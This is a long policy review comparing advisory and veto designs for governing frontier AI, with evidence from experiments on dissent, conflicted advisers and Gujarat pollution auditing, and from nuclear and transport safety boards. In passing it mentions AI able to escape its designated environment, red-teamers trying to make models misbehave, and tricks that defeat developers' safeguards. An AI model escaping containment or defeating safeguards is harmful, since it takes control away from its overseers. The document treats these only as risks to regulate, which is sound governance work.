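Four prohibitions would apply even to models below the thresholds. They cover AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks, AI that can escape its designated environment, AI that improves or develops other AI, and AI without a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument that a system won't use its dangerous capabilities. If a developer broke a prohibition, the regulator could revoke its licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges.

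An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown, while a Scientific Advisory Group would advise it on capabilities and risks. This would give the regulator powers of prior approval and emergency shutdown. The proposal doesn't specify anyone who could override the board. It also doesn't require the board to respond to the group's advice, so outsiders might never learn that the board had ignored it.

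The American version of ControlAI's proposal also has the regulator assess threats, scenarios and trends. This is close to what the Scenario Laboratory and the risk monitor do, except that the analysts would work for the body that grants licences. Their warnings would reach the decision-makers quickly, but they may find it awkward to warn about a model that their colleagues recently approved.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) separates the two roles in its plan for a single US project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or reject key decisions, particularly whether to train a new model or expand a system's permissions. A different team, with no role in managing the risks, would estimate the probability of catastrophe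 at each checkpoint. Technical staff as well as leaders could start an emergency pause, which helps if staff learn of a problem before leaders do.

### Who should control the use of research

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, call institutional veto power a missing "governance primitive", or basic building block. They write about the military use of AI research rather than catastrophe in general. They argue that universities and companies produce plenty of ethics statements and impact assessments, but that nobody has the authority to act on them. These documents can even do harm if an institution assumes it has dealt with a risk because it has considered it.

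Their veto would have defined triggers, such as credible evidence of military integration, surveillance aimed at marginalised groups or breaches of international law. A committee would decide, and there would be an appeal procedure and protection against retaliation. Universities could write the veto into their licensing contracts, and funders could make it a condition of grants, so the veto wouldn't need a new treaty. One sample grant condition requires a committee of at least two academics, one ethics or policy expert and two representatives of communities that the research might affect.

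The paper is inconsistent about how far the veto extends. It says the veto covers transfer and deployment but not inquiry or publication, yet the sample grant condition requires the committee to review some research before publication. The difference matters a lot for AI because publishing a model's weights can amount to deploying it everywhere.

The paper also includes a small mathematical model of why ethics without a veto fails. If n actors share responsibility and each coordinates with the others with probability α, the fraction of responsibility that anyone can enforce is α^(n−1)/n. With the default values of six actors and α = 0.95, this is about 13%. The model defines the fraction as 100% when there is a veto.

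The model's treatment of competition has the same problem. With the default values, institutions that compete for military funding settle at about 15% of full restraint, and adding a veto sets their restraint to whatever level the veto enforces. The equations illustrate how scattered responsibility can weaken, but they can't test whether a veto would help because they don't allow for a veto body that is mistaken or captured.

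### Alarms that tighten the rules

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, also worries that people discover risks without acting on them, but proposes something between advice and a veto. The proposal is modeled on banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. The Basel III standards make banks hold more capital against riskier assets, and "macro-prudential" rules address dangers that build up across the whole financial system. Mehta would apply similar rules to the AI systems that developers use inside their own companies, which are often more capable than the public versions and are covered by few laws.

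In the first half of the scheme, company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators would report findings to a government clearinghouse, which would pass each one to a working group on the relevant threat. The groups would agree in advance how to respond, for instance by isolating a network or revoking access. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, would receive the reports. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would do the technical evaluation. A clearinghouse could detect patterns that no single company can see, such as the same trick defeating the safeguards of two developers' models within a few weeks.

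The second half bases requirements on risk by scoring each model in three ways. "Effective compute-at-risk" is C × A × R, where C is the effective computation used in training. A measures how autonomously the model can act, and R measures how many users and other systems it can affect, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A completely isolated model would score zero however capable it was, so Mehta sets a minimum value of R for the most capable models.

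Another score counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, giving more weight to independent testers and to those with better access. Under the paper's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours by fully independent testers count as 1,000 if the testers can examine the model's internals, but as 200 if they can only send it queries. The last score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Worse scores lead to tighter controls, such as network isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment or compulsory audits. If a model crosses a danger threshold that the developer and coordinator declared in advance, the controls tighten immediately.

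These controls would set conditions on AI systems rather than block them. Mehta proposes a voluntary pilot that could later become law, and neither US agency currently has a mandate to make companies report AI incidents or accept the controls, so only the company can stop a system during the pilot. A public index would track how fast AI capabilities were rising. The coordinator would have to address the index openly when setting requirements but could depart from it, an obligation similar to the duty to respond.

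Mehta acknowledges limits to the banking comparison. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but AI capability has no equivalent. AI can advance substantially in weeks, while credit cycles take years, and no central bank can rescue everyone if the safeguards fail. The three scores could therefore provide false reassurance. Mehta proposes treating them as measurements that a pilot would test and correct. This is sensible, but companies that volunteer for a pilot may have less reason to game the scores than companies that face binding limits later.

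### Vetoes for Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to be catastrophic, has drafted a treaty to stop anyone building it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP outright, so no regulator would have to refuse them. That limit is a tenth of the size at which ControlAI's training licence begins. Developers could do runs below 10^22 FLOP without permission.

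Between those limits, a developer would have to show its code and data to a Coalition Technical Body and get written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either inspector could refuse. The technical body could also pause a run if monitoring revealed worrying abilities.

To make the limits enforceable, governments would have to declare and monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A hidden cluster of that size, running at full speed, would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10^24.

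An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would oversee the technical body. The council could act only by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. If read literally, this lets either government cancel a pause that inspectors have imposed on its own company's training run.

The technical body's director-general could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but only for thirty days. Suppose researchers find a method that makes runs of 10^23 FLOP dangerous, and the director-general lowers the ban to that level. If either government objects, the old limit returns a month later. This could matter a lot over time, because the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, according to an estimate cited by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in a shorter version of the agreement presented in 2026 under the same title.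 At that rate, three years of progress would let a run of about 4 × 10^22 FLOP do what 10^24 does today. The draft treaty also restricts research to try to slow this progress, but a limit that nobody can lower would still become weaker every year that progress continued.

A political reason to give the two governments so much power is that the treaty can't work without them. An earlier draft, *Article III* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had a 15-member council, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and a conference in which every member state had one vote. A two-member council is quicker and easier to negotiate, but deadlock is more likely if relations sour. Even without its veto, an unhappy government could leave the treaty. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), withdrawal takes 12 months' notice, during which the other member states may act to stop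 the departing state from keeping the capacity to build superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues accept that the treaty's monitoring of chips and researchers could help authoritarian governments. They think the present race is more dangerous in that respect, because it could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. They also acknowledge that their plan doesn't yet have the political will behind it. They suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has a long record of success and experts agree that the methods work. Somebody would have to certify that agreement, so even a treaty built around prohibition would eventually depend on scientific advice.

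### What the 2023 blueprints proposed

Several of the best-known designs from 2023 gave experts no power to block anything. That year, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman called for an International Panel on AI Safety modeled on the UN's climate panel. *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, said that model would face challenges when applied to AI.

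*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed four institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus, and an Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance. A third institution would widen access to AI, and a fourth would carry out safety research. The paper warned that the commission would have little research on advanced AI to work with and would have to resist politicisation. When the evidence is thin, experts have to rely more on judgement, so a government that dislikes their conclusion can more easily call it political.

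*Frontier AI Regulation* went further and considered national authorities that could license companies or punish them for breaking safety standards. It warned that regulation could stifle innovation and could also move too slowly to keep up with AI. Staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI contributed to both papers. They had useful knowledge, and listing them openly lets readers allow for their interests. But Stigler's theory would predict that large companies favour rules they can afford to follow and newcomers can't.

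In more recent work, Mehta discusses capture in greater detail and suggests a waiting period before officials can join AI companies, public records of private meetings and enough in-house expertise for regulators to check what companies tell them. Mehta also worries about the reverse problem, where a government uses the clearinghouse to spy on AI companies, demand backdoors or punish firms that have fallen out of favour. The proposed remedies include limits on how officials may use the reports, access to the courts and a law that expires unless the legislature renews it.

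### Experts or elected authorities

The designs differ on who should make the final decision. The plan for a single US project gives binding authority to technical experts, while MIRI gives it to governments. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* says that decisions about managing frontier risks should go through representative government. Sahoo and colleagues want the communities most exposed to military AI to hold vetoes, and reject consultation alone.

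Experts can interpret a strange test result faster than a minister can, and in Dessein's model, delegating to them is better if their aims are close enough to the minister's. But the decision to block an AI model also depends on how many safe models society is willing to block to stop one dangerous one. Technical knowledge doesn't settle that, and elected politicians at least have to answer to the voters who live with the consequences.

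One compromise is to let experts impose a short block and have politicians decide whether to extend it, as in MIRI's thirty-day rule. How cautious this is depends largely on what happens if the politicians do nothing. Under MIRI's rule, an emergency limit lapses unless both governments approve it. Keeping the limit in place until both agreed to lift it would be far more cautious, even with the same people deciding.

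Elected authorities also need assessments of AI models to base their decisions on. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for specifying its structural elements, especially the pre-emption of state laws by federal law, much more fully than its measurement methods, thresholds and assessors. A government that adopted the structural elements first could remove the protection of state laws before it had a reliable way to tell which models were dangerous.

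### Should AI companies have a say?

If Anyone Builds It argues that a workable plan can't depend on the agreement of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that his agreement wouldn't be enough anyway. If he tried to close OpenAI, the company and its partner Microsoft might replace him, and if OpenAI did close, its rivals would carry on. It argues that policymakers should instead consult independent researchers and people who know about chips, data centres and monitoring foreign compliance.

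Mehta gives companies a larger role. Their staff would rotate through the working groups, standing aside when a conflict arose, and companies would have seats on the oversight board and help set thresholds. These roles don't include a veto, but each company has something very much like one in the pilot because participation is voluntary.

The disagreement is partly about whether voluntary schemes lead to binding ones. Mehta hopes that a pilot would produce a tested specification for later legislation. Anyone who shares MIRI's view of the danger will see a risk that the pilot becomes a reason to postpone legislation. Neither side offers much evidence about which outcome is more likely.

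Even without a formal veto, companies can also obstruct a regulator by withholding information. MIRI's draft addresses this by allowing a training run to be refused when the technical body is not given enough access to data. Any prior approval scheme could copy that rule. Companies would still supply the evidence, but they would gain nothing by delaying it.

### Is advice without power worth building?

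*International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new AI institutions, so many designs already exist. *Best practices already exist*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that finding more best practices isn't the main bottleneck in AI governance. It describes about ten civil-society organisations that privately believed in an existential risk from AI but signed a joint document that named no risks. If advisers leave out their main concern to remain acceptable, more advisory bodies won't help much. Sahoo and colleagues go further and say that recommendations and voluntary frameworks "consistently fail to constrain motivated actors".

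In an essay on what it calls "radical optionality", the legal research organisation LawAI argues that governments should rapidly build institutions, sources of information and legal authorities so that they can respond competently as AI changes. It also wants them to avoid overregulation in the short term. MIRI also expects to start with weaker measures. Its suggested path begins with limited information sharing and research on verification, then moves to secure communication channels and advance notice of major training runs, and later to binding limits.

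These arguments are compatible if the advisory body creates what a later veto would need, such as trained inspectors, reliable tests and a habit of sharing information. LawAI's inclusion of legal authorities is important because an official who receives a convincing warning but needs a new law before acting may well be too late. Advice alone is a poor substitute for a veto when its recipients profit from ignoring it, but a veto body that opens without tests or experienced staff would have little basis for its decisions.

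### The designs compared

| Design | Who advises | Who can block | What triggers a block | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Galactic Institutions* | Five bodies, including a scenario laboratory, a risk monitor and an ombudsman | Two veto bodies, which the third post doesn't name | Third post doesn't specify | Third post doesn't specify |
| ControlAI | Scientific Advisory Group | The regulator, through licences; its AI Safety Board, through shutdown orders | Missing licence, prohibited capability or the board's judgement | Proposal names nobody |
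| *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* | Separate risk-monitoring team | Board of technical experts; staff and leaders can start an emergency pause | Key decisions, such as training a new model | Congress, by changing the law |
| Sahoo and colleagues | Existing ethics reviewers | Committees that include affected communities | Credible military use, abusive surveillance or breach of international law | An appeal procedure |
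| Mehta | Finders, clearinghouse and working groups | Only the company during the pilot; a regulator if the scheme becomes law | Poor risk scores or a danger threshold | Courts, under the proposed safeguards |
| MIRI | Coalition Technical Body, which also has powers of its own | US and Chinese inspectors; the technical body can pause runs | Runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval; treaty bans those above 10^24 | Either council member can veto the technical body's decisions |
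| Ho and colleagues | Commission on Frontier AI | Nobody in the commission | None | No block to override |
| *Frontier AI Regulation* | Outside experts who examine models | A national supervisor or licensing authority | Breach of safety standards or missing licence | Depends on the national law |

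## Controlled experiments on dissent, conflicted advice and auditing

No experiment has randomly assigned advisory bodies to some AI developers and veto bodies to others, but researchers have tested some of the components, including critics whose job is to object, advisers who profit from bad advice, and auditors who depend on the firms they inspect. The most informative experiment changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at factories in India. The auditors could only report what they found, but the regulator who read their reports could shut a factory down.

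### Critics who mean it

Psychologists have studied two ways of building disagreement into a decision. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks the group's plan. Dialectical inquiry has someone draw up a rival plan from opposite assumptions, and the group debates both. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of earlier experiments found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who didn't. Valacich and Schwenk report in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* that, in past research, groups also performed better with either technique than with expert advice that had no conflict built in.

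These comparisons show that an appointed critic is better than none, but not whether one is as good as a sincere critic, which Charlan Nemeth's group tested separately. In one of their experiments, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), each participant considered a compensation case and read arguments attributed to other participants but written by the researchers. Two of these supposed participants shared the real participant's preference for a low payment, while a third either agreed or argued for a high one. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, and others knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter's arguments were identical in both cases, but the role-played dissent mostly led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

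Perhaps people discounted the devil's advocate because they couldn't tell what that person really believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested this with three kinds of advocate: one whose own opinion was unknown, one known to agree with the assigned argument and one known to disagree with it. A sincere dissenter led groups to more and better solutions than any of the three. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests this is because you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

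A safety board that wants dissent should therefore probably recruit people who already disagree, rather than have its members take turns playing the critic. But sincere critics may want a different outcome than the decision-maker does and slant their advice, as in Crawford and Sobel's model. Nemeth's experiments also measured thoughts and solutions, whereas a board has to be right about a particular release. The compensation case can't test Dewatripont and Tirole's claim that opposed advocates search harder for evidence, because the researchers wrote the arguments.

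### Advisers who declare an interest

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest rely on disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested whether disclosure works. Participants guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had a better view of it, and some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. In one version of the experiment, participants learned of their advisers' incentive.

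Disclosing the advisers' conflict of interest didn't protect the people they advised. Those people discounted the biased advice too little, even when they knew about the incentive, and the advisers exaggerated more once it was disclosed. According to Cain and colleagues, advisers did this because they felt the warning gave them moral permission to be biased, and because they had a strategic reason to offset the discount they expected.

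Suppose an evaluator who wants more work from a developer normally understates a model's risk by 10 points on a 100-point scale. After declaring her interest, she understates it by 20. If readers then add back only 5 points, their estimate is 15 points too low, which is worse than if she had declared nothing.

In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) ran follow-up experiments on both the strategic exaggeration and the sense of moral permission. The laboratory evidence is mixed. Some researchers have found that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduce the harm from disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is deliberately lying.

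AI evaluators with a conflict of interest may well believe what they write, so their bias will be harder to spot. Even readers who know that AI company staff contributed to the 2023 governance papers will probably correct too little for the staff's interests.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Disclosing a conflict of interest does not remove it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tried to remove one in an experiment with the Pollution Control Board of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required plants that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the plant and the board. The conflict arose because each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

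The formal safeguards were strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants in the old system said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

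The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions, and ran for two years from 2009. The researchers randomly put about half of the plants into a new system with four changes:

- Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
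- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Toward the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to some plants in the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the colleges' readings showed that 59% did.

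Auditors seem to have favoured numbers slightly below the limit, which showed compliance without attracting attention. This table gives the share of particulate readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit:

| System | Auditors' readings | Colleges' readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant, compared with about 5% in the new system. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants in the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't fully explain the improvement.

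The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. A reputation for leniency stays valuable to auditors if plants still choose them, even with some rechecks, and an auditor whose readings nobody rechecks can take a bribe on top of the higher fee.

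The blogger gulzar05 (2015) objected that the old system was a straw man, since it is unsurprising that independent auditors do better than ones the factories choose and pay. This is a fair reason not to expect an 80% improvement elsewhere, because AI evaluators who already do careful work have less room to improve. But gulzar05 thereby concedes the main point, that an arrangement this common can produce nearly worthless reports.

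### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants themselves. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system, and J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports a 28% reduction. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.40 standard deviations. It depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

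Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. This is probably because the board mostly reserved severe penalties for extreme pollution. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in less than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, compared with more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit.

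Honest reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where owners expected the regulator to act on them. This is the experiment's most useful lesson about advice and vetoes, but it is one of the less certain findings because the researchers randomised the auditing and not the penalties.

### More inspections did less than expected

Inspecting plants more often, a simpler way to catch polluters, raised compliance only slightly in a separate experiment with an Indian environmental regulator. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate for a treatment group of plants and assigned the extra inspections at random. They suspect the effect was small because the random visits were poorly targeted.

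When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit the ones it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Using a model fitted to the experiment, Duflo and colleagues estimate that these inspections cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That estimate comes from a simulation, so it deserves less confidence than the small effect of the extra visits.

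Assigning auditors to plants at random helped in the audit experiment, while choosing at random which plants got extra attention apparently hurt in this one. An AI regulator could therefore pick its testers by lot but concentrate their testing on the most worrying models. It would need some idea of which models those were, and even the pollution regulator, whose targeting was fairly successful, had poor information about individual plants.

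A later experiment in Gujarat suggests that incentives matter even when monitoring is good. According to J-PAL, 344 factories in Surat were installing devices to send continuous readings of particulate emissions. Researchers randomly chose half of them for a market in which factories trade the right to pollute. Those factories cut emissions by 20–30% compared with the rest. Both groups were getting the same devices, so the difference presumably came from the market's incentives rather than better measurement.

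### From the experiment to the rulebook

The board's leaders approved the audit reforms in 2012 but also needed permission from the High Court, and the changes took effect only in 2015. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the board adopted random assignment and fixed fees but still had no independent on-site rechecks four years later. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar schemes but did not adopt them.

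In August 2025, India introduced national audit rules that assign auditors at random and bar them from projects where they have financial, family or professional ties (Down To Earth, *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*). Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system still needs pooled fees, so that companies don't pay their auditors directly, and repeat audits of the riskiest cases. Policymakers have therefore found it easier to copy random assignment than the rest of the package. The experiment tested only the full package, so nobody knows how well random assignment works by itself.

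### Auditing an AI developer

The finding about who chooses and pays the auditor should apply fairly well to AI. An evaluator who hopes for a developer's next contract has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues believe that every market for outside audits has this problem, and in every such market they knew of, the audited company hired its own auditor. Legislation that relies on licensed private verifiers, as the FRONTIER Act does, therefore has to settle who assigns them and where their fees come from.

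Some details would have to change for frontier AI developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when a client's business takes time to learn, as a frontier developer's systems probably do. They also point out that auditors in a concentrated market have a stronger reason to protect their reputations, but they think recent American experience shows that reputation isn't enough without oversight.

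Finding enough qualified auditors is a harder problem. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked on the plants in the study, more firms wanted to join the new system than it could use, and separate colleges were available to check the auditors' readings. If only three organisations could competently test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and one of them did the rechecks, a developer would know that its auditor was one of the other two. The three might also be lenient with each other, since each could later have its own work checked by the others.

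Pollution is also much easier to check than the danger of an AI model. A college could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney ten days later and treat its reading as the truth. A second AI evaluator can confirm that the first ran the tests honestly, but both may miss the same danger. Paying evaluators to match each other's results would then reward them for making the same mistake.

Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical idea from a 2012 paper by Rahman that might help. Rahman proposed that whoever hires a monitor should sometimes secretly change what is being monitored, then see whether the monitor reports the change. An AI regulator could plant a known flaw in a copy of a model and reward evaluators who find it. This would give them a reason to look carefully, although they might still miss natural flaws that don't resemble the planted ones.

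There are also too few frontier developers for an experiment like Gujarat's. If there were six and three, chosen at random, got independent auditors, those three would all have better safety records than the other three one time in 20 even if the auditors made no difference. Counting catastrophes would also be impractical. If 1% of releases caused one and better auditing halved that rate, researchers would need roughly 4,700 releases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would have to measure something more common, such as false reports or missed flaws.

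Owners in Gujarat also had a strong reason to take an accurate report seriously. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off utilities at least once at about one in ten of the plants. A developer that gets a bad report from a purely advisory body faces no comparable threat unless its customers, insurers or investors respond to the report.

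## When experts could only advise: reactors, accidents and dangerous research

Factory owners in Gujarat knew that the regulator could act on an auditor's report. Several American safety bodies have worked without that threat, some for decades, and their histories show what happens when the people in charge can reject their advice.

### A reactor on Lake Erie

In 1956 a group of companies led by Walker Cisler of Detroit Edison wanted to build a nuclear reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. They needed a construction permit from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and licensed nuclear power. The AEC asked its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of part-time experts, to review the design. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984) reconstructs what happened next from the AEC's files.

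The reactor, later called Fermi 1, was a fast breeder, a type that can make more nuclear fuel than it uses. It was far larger than the AEC's experimental breeder, whose core had partly melted the previous November for reasons that nobody fully understood. On 6 June the committee wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the reactor could run safely at that site. It also doubted that the necessary experiments would be finished before the planned start-up in 1959 or 1960 unless the AEC expanded its research.

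All the members approved the letter, but they differed on how likely the experiments were to settle the matter. Harvey Brooks, who chaired the subcommittee on fast reactors, was about 95% confident that they would, and said that some colleagues' confidence was as low as 50%. Brooks thought the committee should take the most conservative view of the hazard and leave the AEC to decide what probability of an accident to accept. This is a sensible division of labour, but outsiders can judge the AEC's choice only if they know what the experts told it.

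The AEC tried to keep the letter private. On 28 June its chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking on 8 August, although his agency hadn't yet approved the reactor. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the advisory committee's conclusions aloud to the same subcommittee while arguing for more research money. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy then asked for the whole letter. The AEC sent it with a request for confidentiality, and the Joint Committee returned it. Michigan's governor also asked for a copy, but the AEC refused. Its officials argued that publicity would make advisers less candid.

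On 1 August the commissioners approved the permit by three votes to one, with Murray against, but they took some account of the committee's advice. The permit required the company to solve the safety problems before it could operate the reactor, and in July the company had added a programme of experiments to its application, including many that the committee wanted. The committee's chairman, Rogers McCullough, told his colleagues he didn't think the AEC had gone against them. This arrangement is weak because refusing an operating licence becomes harder once a company has paid for the building. Cisler's group had spent $8 million before it had a permit.

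### Congress chooses publicity over a veto

Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, was furious. In 1957 he proposed to write the safeguards committee into law and have it review every application for a power or test reactor. Its reports would be published, and every application would require a public hearing. The AEC disliked all of this, but it badly wanted a bill on insurance for nuclear accidents, and Anderson attached his proposals to that bill. President Eisenhower signed it on 2 September.

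Representative Chet Holifield proposed an amendment that would have barred the AEC from issuing a licence if the advisory committee's report was adverse, giving the advisers a veto. The House rejected it overwhelmingly. Mazuzan and Walker attribute the rejection to the Joint Committee's influence over other members, so the vote is weak evidence of what Congress thought about vetoes.

The AEC's worry about candour had some basis. When McCullough polled the committee by telephone in 1956, members agreed to give the Joint Committee the reports it had asked for, but most didn't want this to become routine. Still, the committee could be fairly direct in its later public letters, though readers can't tell what it left out. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards recalled its earlier reservations and explained that years of new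 data, some from British and Soviet reactors, had removed them.

### What the 1966 accident proves

On 5 October 1966, as operators were raising the reactor's power, fuel melted in two of its assemblies. A loose piece of zirconium had blocked the flow of coolant. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, the builders had added zirconium liners late in construction to protect the reactor if the core ever melted. The accident injured nobody.

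The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had changed its mind well before the accident. Its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* (1969) records that the committee approved operation at up to 200 megawatts in November 1964. Its main worries in 1956 were how the reactor would respond to rising temperature and whether the building could contain a meltdown, but a loose liner caused the accident. The accident therefore doesn't show that the committee was right in 1956 and the AEC was wrong. If the same experts had held a veto, they would probably have delayed construction for several years and then let the reactor run with the same flaw.

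Brooks came closest to predicting the accident. He warned in 1956 that new technology always brings surprises, that these can be "matters of apparently trivial detail", and that prototypes are built to find them. Even a prototype might not have revealed this problem, because the builders added the liners so late.

### A right to an answer and a right to look

A later nuclear adviser got stronger legal rights. Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 to advise the Energy Secretary on safety at US nuclear weapons sites, according to congressional auditors (GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*, 2025). The board can't close a plant, but the secretary must publicly accept or reject each of its formal recommendations. The board also has a legal right to "prompt and unfettered access" to sites, staff and information. If the secretary denies a request,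 the board must report this to Congress, which it does twice a year. DNFSB (2025) reminded the department of both rules.

The board says the department cooperated fully with it for most of three decades. A serious dispute began in 2018, when the department issued an order restricting what the board could see. *Public comment on nuclear safety board's access to information* (2018), by the watchdog group POGO, pointed out that the order also redefined "public health and safety" to cover only people outside a site's boundaries. The board's Republican and Democratic members objected unanimously, according to the Energy Communities Alliance's *Bipartisan DNFSB calls on DOE, Congress for additional hearings and collaboration* (2018). GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that some of the restrictions had no basis in the board's founding law. The department replaced the order in June 2020, and in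 2021 Congress told the two agencies to put their working arrangements in writing.

The definition mattered because much of the danger is to people on site. In 2019 the board made a recommendation about the tritium plants at the Savannah River site in South Carolina, where a fire after an earthquake could give nearby workers large doses of radiation. The department rejected it. The board then used its power to demand reports, asking for a yearly account of how the department was improving the workers' safety. The board could therefore keep pressing the department after a refusal, although by July 2026 the department had missed that year's deadline for the report.

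By then it had missed many others. DNFSB (2026) told Congress on 10 July that its problems with access were the worst in its history. The department had explicitly denied eight requests in six months, several of them under a memorandum that its leaders issued on 10 March. It had also shut the board's staff out of a regular safety call between weapons sites and withheld the technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from basic safety rules at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas. The access problems kept the board from reviewing the electrical testers that help protect nuclear explosives at Pantex from stray current. In April the board had asked the secretary to explain by 30 May how he would deal with the problems, and he hadn't replied.

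Officials described some of the material as "pre-decisional" or beyond the board's mission. They may well speak more freely without an outsider listening, as the AEC argued in 1956, but a board that sees only finished decisions can't help improve them.

When the department denies access, the law's remedy is another report to Congress, which works only if Congress acts. An advisory body that can't get the data it needs can't respond by withholding permission, as the inspectors in MIRI's draft treaty can. Governments can also weaken a board by leaving its seats empty. The DNFSB had lost its quorum, and its acting chair's departure prolonged the loss, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*. Only one member signed the July report.

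### When another agency makes the rules

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. It recommends changes, but other agencies, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for aviation, decide whether to make them. The transportation secretary must answer the NTSB's recommendations in writing within 90 days but can refuse them.

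How often agencies accept the advice depends heavily on how one counts. In 2025 the NTSB closed 113 recommendations because the recipient had done something acceptable and 12 because it hadn't, an acceptance rate of 90%. But recommendations can also stay open for years after an agency has given an answer that the NTSB considers unacceptable. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* gives these figures for federal transport regulators:

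| Recipient | Closed, acceptable action | Closed, unacceptable action | Open, unacceptable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | 9 | 6 | 60 |
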